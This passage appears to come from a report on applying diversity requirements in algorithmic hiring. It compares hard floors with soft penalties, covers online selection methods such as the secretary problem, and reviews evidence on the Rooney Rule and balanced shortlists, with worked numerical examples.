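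Wang (2026) warns in *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* that, even with a very large weight, a program that searches by small improvements can stop at a solution that breaks the constraint because no small change improves it. Checking the final selection against the floor would catch this.

### A soft rule that turns hard

Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026) compare the two forms directly in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*. They study how to choose one policy, such as a medical treatment, for a whole population while protecting each subgroup. An employer choosing one scoring model for all applicants has a similar problem, with validity in each group as the measure of performance.

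The hard version picks the policy with the best average among those that reach a minimum in every subgroup. The soft version picks the policy with the highest value of

Σ qₗ [ μₗ + γ × min(μₗ − C, 0) ]

where qₗ is subgroup *l*'s share of the population, μₗ is the policy's performance there, C is the minimum and γ is the penalty weight. As γ grows, the soft version becomes the hard one, provided that some policy reaches the minimum everywhere.

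One simulation compares ten policies across three equal subgroups, with a minimum score of 0.2 in each subgroup. The policy with the best average, 0.70, scores only 0.05 in one subgroup. The best policy that meets the minimum in every subgroup averages 0.55. The penalty lowers the first policy's average by 0.05 for each unit of γ, so the choice switches to the second policy at γ = 3.

The true performance figures are unknown in practice. Zhu and colleagues measured how many observations each version needed to choose reliably. The hard version took 853 on average. The soft version took 969 at a penalty weight of 0.5, 1,473 at 1, 3,179 at 5 and 1,080 at 10. Near a weight of 3, the two leading policies are worth almost the same after the penalty, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart, and at exactly 3 no amount would be enough.

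The same thing can happen when selecting people. With a λ of 10, the ten-applicant algorithm gives B its second place because the swap lowers the total score by 9 points, but an error of two points in one score could reverse that. Some CV scores are unstable, so an employer should check whether a slightly different weight would select different people. Under a floor, errors in the scores can also lead to the wrong person being selected or change how many places B gets beyond the minimum, but they cannot take B below the minimum.

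### Requirements that nobody can meet

When no policy reaches the minimum, Zhu and colleagues' hard version returns no policy. In hiring, a hard minimum likewise returns no selection if the pool is too small to meet it, while a penalty still returns a selection whose weighted shortfall is the smallest possible or close to it.

Some hard constraints can be satisfied by hiring nobody, which is not what anyone intended. No group of four from the ten applicants satisfies the four-fifths rule, but hiring nobody does, if the programmer lets the algorithm leave places empty. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, note that doing nothing always satisfies a rule of equal numbers or a minimum share. In their simulated hiring searches, strict equality between groups could leave places unfilled when one group's signals of quality were heavily biased downwards.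 A minimum share, set with some care, avoided this.

With a penalty, the engineer has to decide what counts as the nearest result. *Diversity as Majorization* proves that, when groups do not overlap, a broad class of diversity measures agree on which selections come closest to the target. These measures include squared distance from the target and entropy (a standard measure of how mixed a group is). Suppose an employer wants two people from each of three groups, but one group has only one applicant. Under all these measures, the closest selection includes that applicant, three people from one of the other groups and two from the last. The employer can then use merit to decide which group gets three.

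A hard constraint returns no list when it can't be met, and that is sometimes the better outcome. India's disability law requires an unfilled reserved vacancy to be held over, and an employer with a legal quota needs to know when it has missed it. Software that uses a penalty returns a normal-looking list whether or not the quota is met, so it should report any shortfall alongside the names.

### What the requirement may cost

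A hard constraint applies no matter how many points are lost. If the B applicant with 76 withdrew, the second place would go to the one with 72, for a loss of 13 points instead of 9. If that applicant withdrew too, it would go to the one with 65, for a loss of 20. The floor requires both swaps, but a penalty with a λ of 12 allows neither because each loses more than 12 points.

Linear penalties like this one also limit what any individual can lose. If an A applicant lost a place to a B applicant who scored more than 12 points lower, swapping them back would gain more points than the added penalty took away, so the algorithm would already have done it. An employer using a linear penalty can therefore promise applicants that nobody will lose a place to someone more than λ points below them, which an employer using a floor cannot.

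Whether an employer should want a fixed number or a fixed price depends on how uncertain the pool is and how much a shortfall matters. Çelebi and Flynn (2024), in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, study this for school places, comparing reserved places with a flat bonus for minority applicants when nobody knows in advance how the groups' scores will compare. In their simplest model, the advantage of the bonus over the reserve is

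(κ/2) × (1 − κγβ) × Var(ω)

Here ω is the majority's score, which varies from year to year, and κ is the number of extra minority students that each unit of bonus brings in. The first minority student is worth γ to the school, and β sets how quickly the value of another falls as the school admits more.

The formula balances two effects. With a bonus, a school admits more minority students in years when they score relatively well and fewer when they do not, which improves quality. Reserved places keep the number steady, which helps a school if a bad year would do it serious harm. The bonus is better when κγβ is below 1, and reserved places are better when it is above 1. Greater uncertainty widens the gap between the two but never changes which is better.

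A flat bonus is the best possible rule only for an institution that values every extra minority admission equally, and a quota is best only for one that is extremely averse to falling short of its target. Most employers are probably somewhere in between, which is an argument for a mixed design.

### The scale of the scores

A penalty weight is measured in points, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If a vendor divides all the scores by 100, the switching weights of 9, 16 and 27 in the ten-applicant example become 0.09, 0.16 and 0.27. A λ of 5, which had no effect before, then has the same effect as a hard floor. If the vendor multiplies the scores by ten instead, a λ of 12 no longer has any effect.

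An engineer can fix this by stating λ in standard deviations of the score, but this works only if the new scale is a stretched or shifted version of the old one. Many tests report percentiles or ranks. If the ten applicants' scores become ranks, from ten for the highest to one for the lowest, the three swaps lose 4, 7 and 9 points. The third swap used to lose three times as many points as the first and now loses a little over twice as many, so no single conversion of the weight works for all three swaps.

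A floor on groups that don't overlap depends only on how applicants are ranked, so none of these changes affects it. This also makes a floor attractive when scores have low validity. A penalty of 12 points sets a sensible limit if a 12-point difference reliably indicates better work. If the difference means very little, the data can't justify such an exact limit.

### Averages and selection rates

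A training penalty usually narrows the gap between the groups' average scores, but the law and the employer's own targets usually concern who passes. How the gap in average scores relates to who passes depends on the cut-off.

Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and 20% of the majority pass. The cut-off is then 0.84 standard deviations above the majority's average. An impact ratio of 0.8 requires 16% of the minority to pass, which means a cut-off 0.99 standard deviations above the minority's average. The averages can therefore differ by only 0.15. The same calculation at other pass rates gives:

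| Majority applicants who pass | Minority applicants who must pass | Largest *d* for an impact ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.11 |

A model with a *d* of 0.2 would meet the four-fifths rule as a first screen that passes half the applicants, but fail it as a final stage that selects one in twenty. A more selective stage puts the cut-off further out in the distribution, where a small difference in averages has a larger effect on the ratio of the groups' selection rates.

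Even when two groups have the same average score, their pass rates can differ if their scores are spread differently. If the minority's standard deviation is 20% smaller than the majority's, both groups pass at the same rate when the cut-off is at the average. But at a cut-off that 5% of the majority pass, only about 2% of the minority do, an impact ratio of 0.4. A penalty on the difference in averages would be zero, so it would not correct this gap.

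An engineer can penalise the difference in pass rates directly, at the cut-off the employer expects to use. But pass rates change in jumps as individual applicants cross the cut-off, so training methods that work by small adjustments need a smooth approximation. A hard floor at selection counts people, so it needs no approximation, but it uses the group label.

### Three traits and two places

Overlapping traits cause the least obvious difference. An employer has two places and wants at least one woman, one minority applicant and one older applicant. Five people apply:

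| Applicant | Woman | Minority | Older | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | 10 |
| 2 | | | | 10 |
| 3 | yes | yes | | 6 |
| 4 | yes | | yes | 6 |
| 5 | | yes | yes | 6 |

Any two of the last three candidates meet every floor and together score 12. Replacing either of them with someone who scores 10 leaves one trait unrepresented, so 12 is the best permitted total.

Algorithms commonly find multipliers by relaxing the problem to allow fractions of people. Half of each of the last three applicants provides exactly one woman, one minority applicant and one older applicant, and fills one and a half places. Half of an applicant who scores 10 fills the remaining half place. The total score is 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 more than any real selection can reach. This difference is called a duality gap.

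The relaxed problem gives each floor a multiplier of 2. If the algorithm adds 2 points for each trait, the last three applicants rise from 6 to 10 and all five tie. The adjusted scores then do not distinguish a pair that meets every floor from one that meets none. A lottery among the tied applicants can meet the floors on average, but some individual draws will miss them.

The rule that a shortfall penalty only has to exceed the multiplier also fails. With a charge of 3 for each unmet floor, one applicant with a 10 and one with a 6 are worth 16 − 3 = 13, which beats the permitted pair's 12. The charge has to exceed 4, twice the multiplier, for the algorithm to meet all three floors.

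Sometimes no set of flat bonuses works. Suppose a sixth applicant has all three traits and a score of 3. The best permitted pair is now this applicant and an applicant who scored 10, for a total of 13. For the sixth applicant to overtake the three who scored 6, the bonus for each trait must be at least 3. But bonuses of that size raise those three to at least 12, above the applicant who scored 10, so flat bonuses cannot select the best pair, while a shortfall penalty above 3 does.

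None of this happens when two traits, such as sex and ethnicity, each divide the whole pool into separate groups, because the network method described earlier never needs to split anyone. A problem with a duality gap can also still be easy to solve. In the original five-person pool, nobody has more than two of the traits, so Celis and colleagues' matching method would find the best pair quickly. But an engineer who reports the relaxed total would give the quality loss as 6 when it is really 8. With a handful of traits, it is safer to solve the integer programme.

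### Who can see the rule

Anyone who sees a shortlist and knows each candidate's group can check a floor by counting, but can't check a penalty that way. In the ten-applicant example, an employer could announce a penalty and set λ at 5, which would leave the shortlist unchanged. It could also set λ at 1,000, which works just like a floor, and truthfully say that its software contains no quota.

Both supporters and opponents of diversity requirements have reason to prefer a published floor to a penalty. The group A applicant who scored 85 can challenge the floor, because it is plainly the reason they lost the place. Supporters can use the same floor to check that the employer kept its word. To do either under a penalty, they would need to know the penalty's weight, the scale of the scores and who last changed them.

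The best argument for a floor is that people can understand it and debate it. It also does not require anyone to judge what a point of score is worth. However, a floor treats trivial and serious losses of quality alike, and it can put a single rejected applicant at a large disadvantage. A penalty handles both problems and works better when applicant pools vary, so it is the more reasonable rule if the employer publishes the weight. If the weight stays secret, the flexibility mostly benefits whoever controls the software. In the United States, the choice between the two forms makes little legal difference if the rule uses race or sex to select people.

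### Mixed designs

Çelebi and Flynn describe a family of rules that includes both forms. The algorithm ranks the members of each group by score, then adds a number of points that depends on how many higher-scoring members of the same group there are. The employer can publish the points as a table before anyone applies. For group B and four places, it might look like this:

| Rule | Best in B | Second | Third | Fourth |
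|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of two | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Flat bonus of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Penalty of 12 per place short of two | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of one, then a shrinking bonus | unlimited | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The rule in the last row guarantees B one place however many points are lost, gives it a second if that loses no more than 12 points, and gives it a third only if the loss is small. In the ten-applicant pool it selects two people from B. Çelebi and Flynn estimated that a shrinking bonus in Chicago's selective public schools, which reserve places by neighbourhood, would have brought a gain equivalent to removing 37.5% of what the school system lost by failing to admit a diverse class. They inferred how much the system valued diversity from the reserves it chose, so the figure depends on those reserves having reflected its real priorities.

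The order of filling places can also turn a reserve into something like a bonus. Suppose B's best applicant had scored 90 instead of 83. If the employer fills the two reserved places first, B gets only those two. If it fills the two open places first, as India's rules do, the applicant with 90 wins one of them and the next two applicants from B take the reserved places, so B gets three of the four places. In Çelebi and Flynn's simplest model, filling the reserved places last is equivalent to a flat bonus.

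Another option is to prioritize the requirements. *Matching Algorithms under Diversity-Based Reservations* (2023) compares algorithms that treat minimum numbers as first-priority reserved places and higher targets as second-priority ones. The algorithm that best filled both sets of places selected applicants with weaker merit rankings than two of the other algorithms did, so an employer still has to decide how much merit to give up to meet the higher targets.

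An employer can also put the hard limit on quality. The algorithm then selects as many people from B as possible while keeping the total score to at least, say, 95% of the maximum. In the example, that is 330.6 points, which allows two people from B but not three. This suits the managers De Corte and colleagues had in mind, who can name an acceptable loss of quality but not a weight for diversity.

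An engineer can use both forms by training a model with a penalty and then rejecting any version whose expected impact ratio falls below 0.8 on people left out of training. This final check is a hard constraint on the model, and it needs no group labels from live applicants.

The table below assumes that the law permits the form in question.

| Situation | Form that fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
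| The law fixes a number of places | Hard constraint, with a written rule for pools that cannot meet it | A penalty could miss the legal minimum |
| The employer has a voluntary target and pools vary a lot | Shortfall penalty or shrinking bonus, with the points published | It limits the cost in a bad year and the disadvantage to any one applicant |
| A shortfall would do serious harm, such as leaving a women's service with no female staff | Low floor, with a penalty for anything above it | The essential place is guaranteed and the others have a price limit |
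| There are few places and the requirement is an impact ratio | Penalty, or a floor in whole places | Often no selection meets the ratio exactly |
| Scores have low or unknown validity | Floor, while the employer improves the scores | A price in points has little meaning |
| The vendor often retrains the model or changes the scale | Floor, or a penalty reset after each change | An old weight can become far too strong or too weak |
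| Selection cannot use group labels | Penalty in training, then a hard check on the expected impact ratio | The labels are needed only for past data |
| Three or more traits overlap | Hard constraints, solved as an integer programme | Multipliers and flat bonuses can miss the best selection |

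## Applying a requirement when applicants arrive one at a time

Methods that fill floors, apply penalties or reweight tests usually start from a complete list of applicants, which many employers never have. A company that recruits all year sees people as they apply, and a good applicant who waits three months for an answer will often have taken another job. The company has to accept or reject people without knowing who will apply later, so it can't tell whether a floor of two places for group B will be easy or hard to meet.

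### The secretary problem

The simplest model of hiring when applicants arrive one at a time is the secretary problem, which dates from the 1950s according to *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025). An employer with one vacancy sees *n* applicants in random order and wants to hire the best of them. It can compare each applicant with the earlier ones, but it must accept or reject each one on the spot and cannot go back.

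The classical rule is to reject the first *n*/e applicants (about 37%, since e is about 2.718) and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. If the employer rejects fewer applicants at the start, the bar they set is too low, while rejecting more makes it more likely that the best applicant has already been rejected.

To derive the 37%, suppose the employer observes a share *x* of the applicants, and the best one arrives later, at point *t* in the sequence. The employer hires that person only if the best of the earlier arrivals came during the observation period, which has probability *x*/*t*. Adding this up over every *t* from *x* to 1 gives the chance of hiring the best applicant, −*x* ln *x*, which is largest when *x* is 1/e. The chance is then also 1/e, or 37%. The best applicant also has a 37% chance of arriving during the observation period, in which case no later applicant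 is better and the employer must take the last arrival or leave the post empty.

### Floors and last-minute hires

Adding a floor makes last-minute hires much more common. Suppose the ten applicants from the earlier example compete for two places, one for each group, and arrive in this order:

81 (A), 76 (B), 85 (A), 72 (B), 88 (A), 83 (B), 74 (A), 92 (A), 78 (A), 65 (B)

The employer observes the first four applicants, which sets the bar at 85, and then hires the A applicant with 88. Nobody from B clears 85, so B's place is still open when the last applicant arrives, and it goes to that applicant, who has 65, the lowest score in the pool. B's best score is 83, so someone from B can clear the bar only if the four highest scorers all arrive after the first four applicants, which happens in 1 of every 14 possible arrival orders. When the employer does meet the floor, it nearly always does so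 by filling a place still open at the end.

A separate observation period for each group corrects this. Stoyanovich and colleagues published such a method in 2018, and Zehlike and colleagues describe it. In the example, the employer observes two of the six A applicants and one of the four B applicants. The bar for A is again 85, and the applicant with 88 gets the place. The bar for B is 76, so the employer rejects the applicant with 72 and hires the one with 83. The two hires total 171, compared with 153 under the common bar and 175 for the best pair in hindsight. B's best applicant gets the group's place in 46% of all arrival orders. In a quarter of orders, B's best applicant comes first, and the employer still ends up with B's last arrival.

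The method requires a rough estimate of how many people from each group will apply, and a group label for each applicant on arrival. It also sets different cut-off scores for the groups, here 85 and 76. If the scores come from an employment test, American law has banned such separate cut-offs since 1991.

Other versions of the problem have different aims. *Online Selection of Diverse Committees* (2021) covers how to select a representative group while contacting as few people as possible. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* applies ideas from voting theory such as the Method of Equal Shares, which gives voters equal budgets to spend on the candidates they like. This approach protects the people choosing, such as specialists who each prefer candidates from their own field, but it protects a demographic group of applicants only if some of the voters favour them.

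### Paying to find out who is good

An employer can apply a requirement to each hiring round (one vacancy or one batch of vacancies) or to the average over many rounds. For example, a company that hires one engineer at a time can only aim for an equal split between two groups over the years. Aminian and colleagues call a requirement on the average an ex-ante constraint, because it holds in expectation before the search begins.

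The employer in this model has more control than the one in the secretary problem. It already has the candidates on file and knows roughly how good each is likely to be, but it must pay for an interview to learn a candidate's actual value. It chooses whom to interview next and can go back to anyone it has interviewed. It aims to maximise the value of the people it hires minus the cost of the interviews.

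Without a diversity requirement, this is the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Each candidate gets an index, σ, from the equation

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

where v is the candidate's unknown value and c is the cost of the interview. If the employer already had someone worth σ, an interview with this candidate would be just worth its cost. The employer interviews candidates from the highest index down and stops when the best person so far is worth more than every remaining index. With *k* places, it stops when the *k*th best person is.

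Aminian and colleagues turn the requirement into a multiplier, λ, which measures how much expected value the employer loses when the requirement is tightened by one unit. To equalise the expected number of hires from the two groups, the employer adds λ to the value of every B candidate and subtracts it from the value of every A candidate, then follows the same index rule. A computer can find λ easily because the right value is at the lowest point of a convex curve.

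At that λ, some candidates usually tie. Breaking every tie in favour of A gives B, on average, no more hires than the requirement calls for, and breaking every tie in favour of B gives it no fewer. The employer therefore chooses between the two policies at random, with probabilities that make B's average exactly meet the requirement. Aminian and colleagues prove that no other policy that meets the requirement on average has a higher expected result.

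In one example, four candidates compete for one place and each interview costs 1. Each candidate is equally likely to have the higher or the lower value.

| Candidate | Possible values | Index | Index when λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 or 4 | 8 | 7 |
| A2 | 9 or 3 | 7 | 6 |
| B1 | 8 or 2 | 6 | 7 |
| B2 | 7 or 1 | 5 | 6 |

A1's index is 8 because half of (10 − 8) equals the interview cost of 1. Without a requirement, the employer interviews A1, A2, B1 and B2 in that order and stops at the first high value. It hires from B 19% of the time, and its expected result after interview costs is 7.06.

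With a λ of 1, A1 ties with B1 and A2 ties with B2. If A goes first in each tie, the order is A1, B1, A2, B2, and the employer hires from B 31% of the time. If B goes first, the employer hires from B 69% of the time. Choosing between the two orders by coin toss before the search gives exactly 50%. The expected result is 6.56, a quality loss of 0.5, or 7%. A cruder way to reach 50% is to choose a group by coin toss and interview only its candidates, but this lowers the expected result to 5.75, a loss of 19%.

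The same adjustment works for a smaller target. If the employer wanted 40% of its hires to come from B, it would put B first in about 23% of searches, and the quality loss would fall to 0.3.

When the requirement applies to interviews, the method adjusts costs instead of values. Suppose 40% of the interviews should go to B. With a λ of 1, the algorithm treats a B interview as costing 0.4 and an A interview as costing 1.4. These costs produce the same two ties, and the algorithm meets the target by putting B first in one search out of five. Unlike adjusting values, adjusting costs can change the order of candidates within a group, because the same discount raises some candidates' indices more than others'.

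Mixing policies that break ties as far as possible in one direction or the other may not satisfy several requirements at once. Aminian and colleagues give a slower algorithm that finds a mixture that does. They also give an approximate method for longer processes, which they tested on a simulated search with phone interviews, on-site interviews and offers that candidates could decline. Even when equal numbers were required at all three stages, the calculation took less than a minute on a laptop.

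### When scores understate one group

In their main simulations, Aminian and colleagues gave the employer 60 candidates, half from a minority group, and up to 20 places. The two groups were equally good, but the scores the employer saw at interview were too low for minority candidates. A bias factor of 0.7, for example, meant minority candidates scored 70% of what they should have.

With that factor and 20 places, an employer with no requirement hired about ten more people from the majority than from the minority. Requiring equal numbers on average reduced the total score, net of interview costs, by less than 6%. An employer could also make up for the loss by adding places. It needed under 5% more places at a factor of 0.9, about 23% more at 0.75 and about 50% more at 0.6.

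The requirement usually raised the true quality of the hires. As the bias grew, an employer with no requirement passed over more and more good minority candidates, and the true quality of its hires fell quickly. With the requirement, quality stayed almost level until the bias became extreme. The requirement stopped helping when the bias factor fell below about 0.28 with 20 places, or about 0.18 with ten. At that point the algorithm was keeping the numbers equal by leaving places empty, and expensive interviews made this worse.

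The gain in true quality depends on the assumption that the groups are equally good and only the scores are wrong. If the scores were accurate and the majority candidates in a pool were stronger, the same adjustment would lower true quality. The simulations can show how large the effect would be in each case, but not which case an employer is in. Field data, such as Li, Raymond and Bergman's on quotas in rolling hiring, are more useful for that question.

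### Quotas without a forecast

In Aminian and colleagues' model, the employer knows in advance how likely each candidate is to be good. Other algorithms need much less information. In *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee*, Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues (2025) assume that the employer knows only the number of places, the groups and their quotas, and the range of possible values in each group. The employer doesn't know how many people will apply, in what order, or from which groups.

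The basic algorithm of Zargari and colleagues sets aside places for each quota and gives them to the first members of the group who arrive, whatever their value. An applicant who belongs to several groups counts towards each group's quota. The remaining places go to applicants whose value clears a threshold, which rises as the places fill up. The algorithm meets the quotas in every round if enough members of each group apply. They prove that, with the right thresholds, no rule without randomness has a better worst-case guarantee on total value. A randomised version has the best guarantee of any rule.

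The guarantee can fill the reserved places with weaker applicants. If the employer set aside two places for group B in the arrival order above, they would go to the applicants with 76 and 72, and the one with 83 would have to compete for an open place. This algorithm gives B's places to the first arrivals from the group, whereas the careless version of the secretary rule gave B's place to the last. But an employer that doesn't know whether anyone else from B will apply cannot turn away an applicant from the group without risking the quota.

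An employer can more safely wait for later applicants if it knows how many people from each group will apply. Hu, Li and Wu (2025), in *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, study an employer that knows these totals exactly, but not who belongs to more than one group or when anyone will arrive. Their algorithm is designed to make the expected representation of the worst-represented group as high as possible, rather than to meet quotas. It gives some places to people who belong to several groups that are still short of their targets, and saves others for a group whose target would otherwise become unreachable.

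With *d* groups, the algorithm achieves at least 1/(13.7√*d*) of what an employer could have achieved with hindsight, even if applicants arrive in the worst possible order. Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Without exact totals, the best possible guarantee is proportional to 1/*d*, which is much worse when there are many groups.

For an ordinary employer, though, the constant matters more than the square root. With four groups, the formula guarantees less than 4% of the hindsight result, while the 1/*d* guarantee that Hu and colleagues call trivial would be 25%. Their formula gives the higher figure only when there are more than 186 groups. The algorithm may do far better in a real pool, but the theorem does not show that it will.

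### Missing the target in a given round

The main objection to a requirement that holds only on average is that it can fail in any particular round. Suppose a company makes one hire per round, with a 50% chance each time that the person comes from group B. After ten rounds, there is a 5% chance that B has had two hires or fewer. After 100 rounds, B's share will be between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time, but a company that hires twice a year would need 50 years to make that many hires. Meeting the requirement on average also doesn't ensure that an employer meets a legal quota that applies to each year or each board.

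Larger rounds come closer to the target. In Aminian and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the groups in a single round was usually close to zero. But the average depends on the employer's forecasts. If B candidates score lower at interview than the employer expected, the λ it calculated will be too small, and B will fall short over the long run as well.

Supporters of averages reply that a fixed quota for each period forces employers to hire from a group even when its applicants in that period score poorly. Suppose a company hires two people each quarter and at least one must come from B. In the first quarter, the A applicants score 85 and 84 and the B applicants 90 and 86, so the company hires both B applicants. In the second quarter, the A applicants have the same scores, but the only B applicant scores 66. The quota forces the company to hire that person instead of the A applicant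 with 84, a loss of 18 points. A quota of two B hires over the half-year would have let the company hire the top two scorers in both quarters.

Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how often the employer hires. Aminian and colleagues take no position for or against such requirements, but they describe averages as natural for searches repeated many times, such as pre-employment screening. They leave single high-stakes searches, such as for a top executive, to future research. An employer that hires every month can reasonably use an average, or a floor over a year or more. One that fills a few senior posts a decade needs a rule for each round, because it makes too few hires for an average to mean much.

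An employer can also keep a running count and raise λ when B falls behind. This limits long runs of misses without forcing a particular hire at the end of each quarter. In the United States, however, this is even harder to defend legally than a fixed adjustment, because the employer would be changing how the software treats each group in response to the race or sex of earlier hires.

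## Setting the requirement on the shortlist or on the hires

Most diversity requirements in hiring apply to the shortlist, and a manager then hires whoever seems best. In LinkedIn's recruiter search, for example, the recruiter decides whom to contact. According to *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, by Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, 56% of S&P 500 companies reported having a diversity rule for senior-level interviews in 2023. Employers choose this stage partly because quotas on hires are legally risky in the United States. But a floor on the shortlist guarantees only interviews, and the manager still decides how many people from group B get jobs.

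### The Rooney Rule and its record

The best-known interview rule is the National Football League's (NFL) Rooney Rule, which since 2003 has required every team with a head coaching vacancy to interview at least one minority candidate. It is named after Dan Rooney, the Pittsburgh Steelers owner who chaired the committee behind it. In 2020 the NFL raised the minimum to two candidates from outside the club. The league's current page, *The Rooney Rule*, states that women now count towards the two, that the rule also covers general managers and coordinators (the senior assistant coaches), and that each club makes its own final decision. The rule doesn't limit the total number of interviews, so a club can reduce the group's share of them by adding other candidates to the list.

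The results depend on the year. A 2018 league report, Harrison and Bukstein's *Occupational Mobility Patterns*, found that the number of minority head coaches had nearly tripled since 2003. Brooks, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Field Studies*, found that clubs fired eight head coaches at the end of the 2018–19 season, five of them African American, and filled only one vacancy with a coach of colour. By February 2022 the league had one Black head coach, according to Michigan Public (2022). In the 2026 hiring round, clubs filled ten head coaching vacancies, only one of them with a minority candidate, who was not Black. This left three Black head coaches, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Goodell*. The record is better for other posts. TIDES, an institute that grades sports leagues on diversity, reported all-time highs for people of colour among assistant coaches and general managers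 in 2023.

These counts are weak evidence about the rule. A few sackings can change the total a lot, and there is no similar league without the rule for comparison. Comparing interviews with hires is more useful. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite two analyses of 2015 to 2022, in which Black candidates got about a third of the interviews but only 8 of the 56 jobs. If every interview had been equally likely to lead to a job, they would have got about 19.

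Some coaches say that clubs hold interviews only to comply with the rule. Brian Flores sued the league in 2022, alleging that the New York Giants interviewed him for a job that was never really open to him. The case continues, and the league opposes unsealing notes from a 2018 diversity event (Kaplan, 2026, *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents*). More than 20 coaches described their problems with the rule to ESPN (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026, *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’*). However, the gap between interviews and hires does not prove bad faith. A rule that works as intended adds candidates the club would otherwise have left out, and they will usually have a lower chance of getting the job even if the club judges everyone honestly.

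The Mansfield Rule, a similar policy for American law firms, requires at least 30% of the candidates a firm considers for leadership roles to come from under-represented groups. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cecchi-Dimeglio, which found that certification under the rule had no noticeable effect on diversity. Firms choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may differ from the rest in other ways.

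### A balanced shortlist that changes no hire

Suppose a manager will hire two of the ten applicants from the earlier example, and the algorithm shortlists four. Only one of the four highest scorers is from group B, so a floor of two group B applicants on the shortlist replaces the A applicant who scored 85 with the B applicant who scored 76.

If the manager ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does, the manager hires the applicants with 92 and 88 from either shortlist. The floor then only takes an interview from one A applicant and gives it to a B applicant who will not be hired. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the score, all four people on the shortlist have the same chance of being hired. The floor then raises B's expected number of hires from 0.5 to 1, which is half of the jobs.

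Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, turn this into a general model. Each applicant has a true quality, a score from the algorithm and a rating from the manager, all normally distributed. Women are a minority of the applicants. In the basic version, women and men have the same average quality, and neither the algorithm nor the manager is biased. The algorithm shortlists equal numbers of women and men, and the manager hires everyone whose rating is above a single threshold. The most important quantity is θ, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's ratings.

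To see why θ matters, take a pool of 30 women and 70 men and a shortlist of ten of each. The algorithm picks the top third of the women but only the top seventh of the men. If scores follow a normal distribution, the shortlisted women average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean and the shortlisted men 1.58, a gap of 0.49. The gap in the manager's ratings is θ times as large:

- When θ is 0, there is no gap, and women get half of the jobs.
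- When θ is 0.43, the gap is 0.21, and women get less than half.
- When θ is 1, the gap is the full 0.49, and women get the 30% they would have got without the floor.

The floor therefore helps less as the algorithm gets better at predicting what the manager will think. Someone comparing the shortlist with the hires might blame the manager for the drop, even though the manager in this model is unbiased.

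Parasurama and Ipeirotis also prove that women get fewer jobs if the algorithm's scores predict the manager's ratings less well for women than for men, because the women it picks for their high scores then impress the manager less. This holds with or without the floor. They further prove that if the algorithm and the manager each keep the same validity, the people hired are better on average when θ is lower, at least up to a certain value of θ, because two separate opinions about an applicant contain more information than the same opinion twice. An employer choosing between two equally valid screening products should therefore prefer the one that agrees less with its managers.

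### Eight technology firms

To find out how large θ is in practice, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records from eight US technology companies covering 799,108 applicants, 40% of them women, and 3,608 postings. The average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screen, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers.

The records contain decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one language model to predict from CVs and job descriptions who would pass the screen, and another to predict whom the manager would pass at first interview. They used the two models' predictions as scores and ratings. The first model ranked a person who passed the screen above one who did not 83% of the time. The manager's decisions were harder to predict, and the second model's figure was 68%.

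The average θ was 0.43. The table shows what the theoretical model implies for postings where women were less than half of the applicants.

| Job type | θ | Women among applicants | Women among hires after an equal shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.44 | 36% | 44% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 43% |
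| Customer service and account management | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| Business development and operations | 0.41 | 38% | 45% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| All | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

Overall, an equal shortlist raised women's share of hires by ten percentage points, closing about half the gap to parity. Engineering gained the most, 13 points, but still ended with the lowest share of women. "Hires" here means people who pass the first interview, and the figures assume that later stages treat men and women alike.

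Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute the differences between job types mainly to θ, which they think is higher where a CV shows the relevant skills clearly. The table supports this only weakly. Finance has the highest θ and legal the lowest, yet both start at 35% women and finance ends with a slightly higher share. Jobs also differ in other ways, such as how many people pass each stage. A regression across 254 postings is a better test because it accounts for the share of women among the applicants. In it, a rise in θ from 0.2 to 0.43 goes with a fall of about seven percentage points in women's share of hires. The effect disappears at a θ of about 0.58, whereas the theory predicts that it continues.

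The estimates of θ are also probably too high. Both language models read the same CVs, but real managers also respond to what happens in the interview, which a CV cannot predict. Real managers therefore probably agree with the screen less than the estimates suggest, and an equal shortlist would then help more than the table shows.

### A screen that complements the manager

If agreement between the screen and the manager weakens the floor, an engineer can take the manager's view into account when choosing a shortlist. Suppose the manager would rate the A applicants with scores of 92 and 88 at 90 and 80, and the four B applicants, from the highest score to the lowest, at 70, 68, 86 and 60. From the usual balanced shortlist, the manager hires the two A applicants, whose ratings average 85. If the B applicant with a score of 72 and a rating of 86 replaces the B applicant with a score of 76,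 the manager hires one person from each group, and the average rating of the hires rises to 88.

The algorithm that Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose looks for applicants whom the manager would favour but the usual screen overlooks. It predicts the manager's rating of every applicant, then shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high scores while keeping the two groups' average predicted ratings as close as possible. In the example, the new shortlist cuts the gap in average ratings from 16 points to 7.

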